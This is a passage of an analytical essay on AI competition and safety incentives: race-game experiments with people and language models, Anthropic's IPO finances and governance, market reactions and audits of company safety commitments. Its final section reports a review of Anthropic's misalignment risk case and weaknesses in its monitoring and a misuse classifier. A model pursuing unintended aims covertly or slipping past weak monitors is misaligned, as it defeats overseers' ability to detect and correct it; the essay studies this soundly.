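The evidence for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind drives people to be unsafe, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In a version that leaves out players' first moves, the increase is about a quarter and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those in front more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers concluded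 that the state of the race matters more than a person's attitude to risk. Their data support this for the rival's last move, but only weakly for falling behind.

Results like these deserve less weight than a registered prediction that succeeds. Registration limits researchers to a few tests, so a significant result is unlikely to be luck. Once those tests find nothing, researchers can look for effects of the rival's last move, the player's own last move, the gap between them, the opening move and any combination of these. Someone who tests 20 unrelated patterns in pure noise can expect one of them to reach p = 0.05, and the evidence for an effect of falling behind is about that strong. Copying is more believable because its p-values in the main analysis are 0.001 and 0.002, and because people also copy each other in many other repeated games.

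Even so, the experimenters did not control the rival's moves. Both players' moves depend on the whole history of their race, so the two could become less safe together without either copying the other. Pairing people with a programmed rival that moves at random would show whether people copy their rival.

### From a £2 prize to a company

The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less safe. Participants received a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5, and with so little at stake, some may have chosen Unsafe just to make the game more interesting. A company's directors have far more to lose, and before they decide, they hear from lawyers and safety staff as well as investors who don't want to fall behind. It is therefore hard to say whether a board would copy a rival more or less readily than one person playing online.

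The setback is a bigger problem for comparing the game with real companies. The winner of the game bears all the damage from its own unsafe choices, while an AI company bears only part of the damage its model causes and so has less financial reason to be careful. But some participants might have played more safely if their choices could have hurt other people, which wasn't possible in the game.

In this game, the loser can also expect to score more than the winner. Suppose a player in the 90% group starts with Safe and then copies a rival who always chooses Unsafe. The player stays half a step behind for the whole race and can expect about 17 points, while the rival wins and can expect 12. Coming second would not protect a real company in this way if the winner's model caused a catastrophe that hit everyone.

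Players also saw each other's choices after every round. Companies can hide what they do with internal models, and competitors can't copy a safety decision they don't know about. The copying result is therefore most relevant to public decisions, such as releasing a model or dropping a promise.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against itself, and compared their choices with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano (54%) about as often, and Google's three Gemini models (73% to 83%) more often.

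People and the models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. The researchers grouped games by the similarity of their first five rounds and found eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, but people did not switch in this way. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next one. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in this respect, and the pattern was weaker in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

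When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the AI models' unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The stronger models may understand the game better, but nobody has tested them on this.

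The researchers then extended the race to three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Several economic models predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but neither AI model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. This is a weak test of that prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the points on offer in each round also changed with the number of players.

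With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because unsafe moves put players in the lead, so the leaders are mostly players who were already less safe. This could also make the effect of falling behind harder to measure in the human data.

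These results are good evidence of how sensitive language models are to their instructions, but very weak evidence of how executives behave. They would be more directly relevant if a company let AI agents make development decisions.

### Penalties and binding pledges

There appears to be no published experiment in which people play this race with a fine for unsafe moves or a penalty for breaking a pledge, so Han's theoretical case for punishing only broken promises is untested on people in this setting. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown as ideas for later studies.

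The payoffs give an idea of how large a fine would have to be to deter unsafe moves. A fine of 1.4 points cancels what an unsafe move earns in its own round but does not affect the prize. In the nine-round example with a maximum risk of 60%, one unsafe move against a safe rival is worth 44 points, so the fine would have to exceed 44 points. If inspectors caught only half of all unsafe moves, it would have to exceed 88 points, nearly as much as the prize.

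An experiment could compare players who make no promise, players who make a promise they can break without penalty, and players who lose a deposit if they break their promise.

### Whether buyers pay more for safety

Safe development always earns less per round in the race game. Customers in a real market could change that by paying enough extra for a safer product. A few experiments have tested whether they would, but none covered protection from the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

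Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels rating the products' data security and privacy as low, medium or high. People said they would pay more for a better rating. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, found the same with 100 people and a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. Both studies asked how much more people would pay for the better-rated product, which encourages them to name a higher price, and nobody had to spend any money.

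Two other results from the 2026 experiment are less encouraging for a careful company. The labels did not change people's opinions of the brands, although each person saw each brand with its label only once. People also trusted products with no label about as much as those with a medium rating, so a company with a poor safety record may be better off without a label unless the law requires one.

In the largest of these experiments, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to make six choices between imaginary subscriptions. The plans varied at random in price and in how they handled data, so Zou could estimate how much more users would pay for each privacy feature.

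| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No people reading the user's conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the user's conversations | $2.97 |

Those are large sums for a consumer subscription, but the purchases were hypothetical. More than 80% of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Price was also the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

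Safety may bring in more customers without letting a company charge each of them more. In a survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an AI service, but trust did not predict how much they would pay. The three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* found that a certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it.

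All these features protect the buyer, whereas safeguards against cyberattacks mostly protect other people and can make the product worse for the buyer. A user might pay $11 a month to keep their conversations private but nothing to prevent a cyberattack on a hospital they don't use.

Researchers could run a more realistic test by selling two versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards, but no one seems to have done so. They could use the method from *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI assistants in which participants bid for a weekly subscription that they might really have to buy. Anyone who bid at least what the service cost to provide got it at that cost, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them.

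## Evidence from revenue, customers and share prices

Company accounts record what customers actually paid, which choices between hypothetical subscriptions cannot show, and share prices reflect what investors expect customers to pay later. Anthropic is the clearest case because it sells little besides its AI models and had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Shares in Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are also publicly traded, but their value depends on search, advertising and rockets as well.

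### What a new model is worth to Anthropic

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). Its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left after most running costs, was 11%. In the first half of the year it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. The accounts also show a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz attributes this to notes that convert into shares, which Anthropic had to revalue as its shares rose in value.

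Investors in Anthropic's IPO paid $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, up 17%, while US share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At that higher price, another report gives a lower valuation of $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The two valuations imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares, so the $1.5 trillion figure probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

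Even the lower valuation is about 19 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors are therefore paying mostly for future growth, and much of that growth depends on models Anthropic hasn't released yet.

By a rough calculation, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower if every new model arrived six weeks late. This assumes that revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45% a quarter and that all of the growth comes from new models. In a quarter the size of the last one, the loss would be $2.6 billion, more than the $1.8 billion of adjusted operating profit. The true cost is probably lower, because existing models also win new customers.

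Anthropic's costs would not fall as much as its revenue. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its computing commitments at about $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at about $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. Its customers, however, can cut their usage fairly quickly. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep its best model on the market.

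Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz blames this partly on the products: many users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But Astra came out on 3 September, so it can explain only the last four weeks of the quarter, and some people attribute the slowdown to seasonal effects.

### Cheaper models from China

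Anthropic could also lose customers over price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential", and an AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

The cheaper models include Chinese ones with open weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, compares the prices of two of them with those of their American rivals. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much closer in price to the leading American models of that month.

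| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running a standard set of tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens to reach an answer that the tests cost only 29% less. It was also less than half as fast. Moonshot AI soon had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

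Taboga argues that cheap models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them. Many customers buy a model as part of a service that includes support, contracts they trust and links to software they already use. In the eighteen months after R1 came out, use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models grew too.

Some customers, however, can switch easily. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied more than two years of records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to over 400 models. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of users bought from at least two providers. People who want to stay with one provider have little reason to use OpenRouter, so these figures overstate how freely the average customer switches. Still, they show that a group of heavy users could adopt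 a rival's new model the day it appears.

Competition from cheap models may also push companies to weaken safeguards. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps said that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models much more cautious about dangerous questions, and wondered whether they would reconsider as they faced Chinese models that answer almost anything. According to Taboga, American companies responded to Kimi K3 with a burst of new products, which is evidence of faster releases but doesn't show that any company weakened its safeguards.

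### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, which lists the risks to its business. Mills found that Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's filing. The length of Anthropic's list is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its models are, because shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk it left out, while adding another warning costs it almost nothing.

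The passages on release timing are more useful, because in them Anthropic admits to conflicts that a company selling shares might prefer not to disclose. It told investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that the models' capabilities might advance faster than it could develop and test safety measures for them. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Anthropic warned that the regulation it campaigns for could affect "how and when we develop or release new models" and slow its growth.

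Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use its own models to speed up AI research. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a unilateral delay. That reading was too pessimistic about short delays, though it may still be right about long ones.

Mills called Anthropic's S-1 filing "an unusually candid warning", but Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The wording supports Mowshowitz about the danger. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but did not say how likely it considered them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the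 chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers the risks to shareholders but has little on the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. The gap exists because the filing is meant to inform investors, so harm to other people belongs in it only if it could hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

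Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. This limits how much compulsory insurance could help the law make Anthropic pay for the damage.

### How far investors can push

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than directors who must put shareholders first. But the law lets them decide how to weigh the three, so it doesn't require them to delay a release.

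Outside shareholders also have few votes. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three of the seven directors. The other shareholders, including the founders, elect three more. Ortutay explains that the trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must approve the appointment. Law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

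Investors who dislike a delay therefore can't vote management out. They can still sell their shares, which reduces the value of employees' shares and makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, far less than its computing commitments. It will have to pay for the rest with revenue or new investment, and both depend on having a competitive model.

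Gadinis also sees an advantage in the listing. Public companies have legal and commercial reasons to answer investors' questions, so outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's safety problems.

### Share prices around model releases

Economists use event studies to estimate how much news changed a company's value. They first use earlier data to estimate how the company's share price usually moves with the market. Suppose it tends to move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of a release and the share price rises 4%, the "abnormal return" is 4% minus 1.5%, or 2.5%. They then add up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days and, where possible, average them over many events.

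The method attributes any unusual price movement in the window to the event. If the company also announced good profits that day, nobody can tell how much of the 2.5% was due to the release. Averaging over many releases helps because the other news differs each time, unless companies tend to time their releases to coincide with other announcements. The method also misses price changes that came before the window because investors expected the release. For example, if everyone expected a model in September, the price may have risen in August.

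Borri and colleagues applied the method to frontier releases, though the firms they studied were not the AI companies themselves. They measured how closely each listed firm's share price follows growth in AI use on OpenRouter, then compared the most and least exposed firms. Over the five days around a release by a frontier provider, the most exposed firms outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known influences on share returns, the difference was 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other providers had a smaller effect. In weeks without a frontier release, the gap was about 0.3%.

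Investors seem to treat a new frontier model as good news for firms that gain from AI. This supports the idea that releases are worth a lot to the economy, but it's only indirect evidence of what they are worth to the developer. It also doesn't show how investors value caution, because a carefully tested model and a rushed one would count equally as releases.

Taboga examines how a release affects competitors. The returns below are price changes that are not adjusted for market movements. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where people bet on the companies' value before any listing. Thin trading makes these prices less reliable.

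| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1 very cheaply, which hurt the chipmaker Nvidia because investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 came with no such claim, and the heaviest losses fell on Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that also sold models just below the frontier and had little other business. If Taboga's reading is correct, companies that depend on selling models stand to lose the most when a rival releases one, so they also have the most to gain from releasing theirs first.

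Taboga makes no causal claim, with good reason. Both windows were during earnings season, and the July one also overlapped with a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. R1 had been out for four days before prices moved, so the January window depends on a retrospective judgement about when investors noticed. Zhipu AI's 35% fall is too large to attribute to the general market, which barely moved by comparison, but the 1.8% fall in Anthropic's futures could easily be noise.

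### Whether share prices reflect AI risk

If investors feared the consequences of risky releases, AI companies' share prices might fall. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests a related idea, that AI risks are "priced". A risk is priced if shares that are more exposed to it earn a different return on average, usually a higher one to compensate investors for bearing it. Shen sorted the topics of 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk, published between 2016 and 2025, into categories of risk, built a daily measure of the news in each category, and estimated how strongly each American share reacts to unexpected changes in these measures.

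Only four categories had enough news to test: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen found that only exposure to misinformation was reliably linked to share returns. Shares with high exposure earned about 0.5% a month more than shares with low exposure, after adjustment for other influences.

The misinformation measure has a misleading name. Shen read the articles behind its largest peaks and found that most were about policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that investors care about how clear AI policy is. This evidence suggests that they pay more attention to what governments may do about AI than to the harm that prompts governments to act.

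The four categories did not include the failure of AI systems, the category closest to a dangerous release, so the study does not show whether investors price that risk. Even a finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because investors can protect themselves against one company's accident by holding shares in many others. They would then demand no extra return for the risk, however bad the accident might be for the company or the public.

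### The day Anthropic announced a delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. That is about $90 billion at the company's first-day valuation of $1.3 trillion.

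A delay that only reduced sales should have lowered the price. One explanation for the rise is that investors think a careful company is less likely to suffer a ruinous accident or a government ban. Another is that they took the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. Unconfirmed rumours had circulated the previous weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which would support the second explanation.

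Relief could also explain it. People who had heard the rumours may have feared an accident, and Amodei wrote that no incident had triggered the decision. Or investors may have noticed that postponing a training run delays some of its costs while the current models still sell.

A company considering a delay can expect the same response only if investors were rewarding caution, not if they were relieved that nothing worse had happened or excited by rumours of a breakthrough. A single price movement can't show which explanation is right, least of all one at the opening of trading in a share that had gained 17% on its first day. The closing price, the movement of the wider market and the reaction to later delays would all help to settle this. The rise is still evidence against the view that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

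### Whether safety sells

Anthropic's defenders often argue that caution is good for business. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier leads others to adopt higher standards. This strategy is far more likely to work if customers prefer the careful company.

In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, Axios reported, based on payment data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on selling to businesses. Its models' skill at coding is an equally plausible cause. Showing that safety won these customers would require evidence of buyers who chose Anthropic over an equally good, equally priced rival because of its safeguards.

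The timing is slightly more informative. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Two months later it had more business customers than OpenAI. The refusal evidently didn't drive customers away in large numbers, and it may have attracted some. Anthropic nevertheless warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

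Anthropic also told investors that any safety controversy or incident, real or perceived, could significantly damage its business. This is a weaker claim than saying that safety attracts customers. A business that uses Claude to handle its customers' data will leave if the model leaks that data, so Anthropic has good reason to prevent leaks. But customers' fear of incidents gives the company a reason to invest only in safety that protects customers, and in enough other safety work to avoid bad publicity.

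### Warnings as marketing and as a burden on rivals

Critics suspect that the warnings are partly marketing. Lansing argues that discussing danger openly is good publicity for Anthropic because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. On this view, a company gets the commercial benefit of caution by describing the risks, whether or not it does much to reduce them.

A second charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Lansing notes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker bill that became law. Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic quietly promoted its own bill in Congress. That bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

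Anthropic answered both charges in its filing. It told investors that the rules it supports would also apply to Anthropic, and could raise its costs and slow its growth relative to competitors. It said regulators had already used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny and might impose stricter requirements on it than on less open companies. It also said its political activity could provoke a backlash. A company that expected only commercial benefits from its warnings about AI would have had little reason to write this, although its lawyers would probably have wanted the passage anyway.

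Anthropic preferred the weaker California law, which applies to large developers, and a federal power that the government could rarely use. If this was regulatory capture, it looks more like an attempt to keep Anthropic's own regulation light than to burden smaller rivals, which would be better served by strict rules with high fixed costs. Anthropic's preferences are also consistent with a sincere belief that stricter rules would be badly designed, and it isn't clear from the filing which motive was stronger.

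Anthropic's own actions are better evidence of whether its warnings are sincere than the rules it proposes. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If the warnings were only marketing, even 14 days would be an unnecessary expense, unless the publicity was worth more. But the proposed wait is at least four times as long, which is roughly consistent with economic models of a race, where a company accepts much more delay when its rivals have to wait too.

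## Outside audits of whether companies keep their promises

Anthropic's 14-day wait should be fairly easy to check, at least for someone inside the company, because Anthropic specified an action and a number of days. Many other promises are vaguer. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including one to empower their trust and safety teams. Anyone checking whether they did so would first have to decide what it would involve.

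### Turning a promise into a score

An auditor first splits each promise into indicators, which are narrow questions that evidence can answer. They then look for evidence, decide whether it is good enough, and add up the results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, making 480 decisions. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the cases separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

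One commitment concerns bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It includes a promise to extend existing bounty programmes to AI systems, which is one of the commitment's two indicators. Adobe got the point because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce also cited its bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its promise, but it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so it didn't get the point. This lowered Salesforce's score by 50 percentage points on the commitment and 3.3 points overall.

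A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Salesforce, for example, may well pay for reports of flaws in its AI. Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and decide what to disclose. That defence is good for bug bounties, which hardly work if outsiders don't know about them, but weaker for the security of model weights, where too much detail could help a thief.

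The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate step towards a promise, whatever else the company was doing. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Which White House promises companies kept

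On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including privacy and child safety | 55% |
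| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 23% |

The top score is misleading because eight of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%. Without the default points, the companies together met exactly half of the remaining indicators.

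The lowest score, for model weight security, is also uncertain. The study's abstract reports 17% because it counts Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but the detailed results give Palantir full marks. Weight security ranks last either way, though some of the companies that scored zero largely don't develop models and so had little to protect.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, met 74% of the indicators on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. These two comparisons largely overlap, because all six Forum members were among the seven early signers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, so the scores give little evidence that signing early mattered in itself.

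Forum membership could have helped companies score higher, since the Forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. Membership also counted directly towards two indicators, but that can explain at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score mostly reflects what a company would have done anyway, and the audit cannot separate that from the effect of the promise.

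### Promises too vague to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They examined companies' promises rather than their conduct, because a company can't break a promise that commits it to nothing definite. A framework got more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

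Of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI's with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest with 8%. No framework described a proper process for finding kinds of risk the company had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, which makes it hard to show later that the company accepted too much.

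The criteria are deliberately demanding, so low scores were likely in such a young industry. But a framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those provisions is already in at least one company's framework, though this doesn't prove that any company could take on all of them at once.

SaferAI scored companies' written frameworks, not whether the companies followed them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company could also score well by defining a clear danger threshold that is too high to matter, while a careful company that writes little would score badly. The ratings are more useful for judging how much outsiders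 could later hold a company to than for judging how carefully it acts.

Rankings can also depend on what an auditor chooses to count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a broader assessment that also considered safety research, among other things, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

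### Grades from a panel of experts

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. It uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The evidence includes test results, reported accidents, and companies' survey answers.

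Seven reviewers graded the companies: the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng; the governance scholar Robert Trager; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The table shows the results alongside those of the other two audits.

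| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House indicators met | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Index grade, Winter 2025 | Index grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Did not sign | None published | D | D- (0.88) |
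| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | None published | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None published | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and doing more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers criticised it for large gaps in its testing and over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time. DeepSeek dropped to an F, and Mistral entered the index in last place. Neither has a published framework, and the reviewers thought Mistral consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments.

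Some of the change in grades may come from the index itself, which had one new reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's lower grade was marginal, since it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, although the score is still listed as a C+ in the index's text. xAI's fall is harder to explain by changes to the index because xAI got no better than a D in any domain.

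The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy, and this affects how it scores companies. On one indicator, companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. On another, they get credit for answering the institute's own survey. If all the indicators in a domain counted equally, these two together would be worth at most 0.14 points, about a tenth of the gap between Anthropic's and Meta's scores.

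The reviewers' own views could matter more. They decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the whole panel thought a company deserved an F or a few harsh graders pulled down the average. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people with no financial stake in a company can still share a strong view of what it should do.

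OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in all three audits. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the audits overlap. The index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, and all three audits depend heavily on what companies publish, which gives an advantage to companies that disclose a lot.

### What auditors learn from private access

An auditor with private access can see some of what a company leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, which covered February to July. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage.

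Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to keep the models aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

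This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears, because Anthropic's business depends on making its models more capable, and greater capability weakens the main reason for thinking the risk is low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had already raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its February report.

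According to the same post, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier meant to help prevent chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. An audit of the written policy would have given Anthropic the same score throughout those months.

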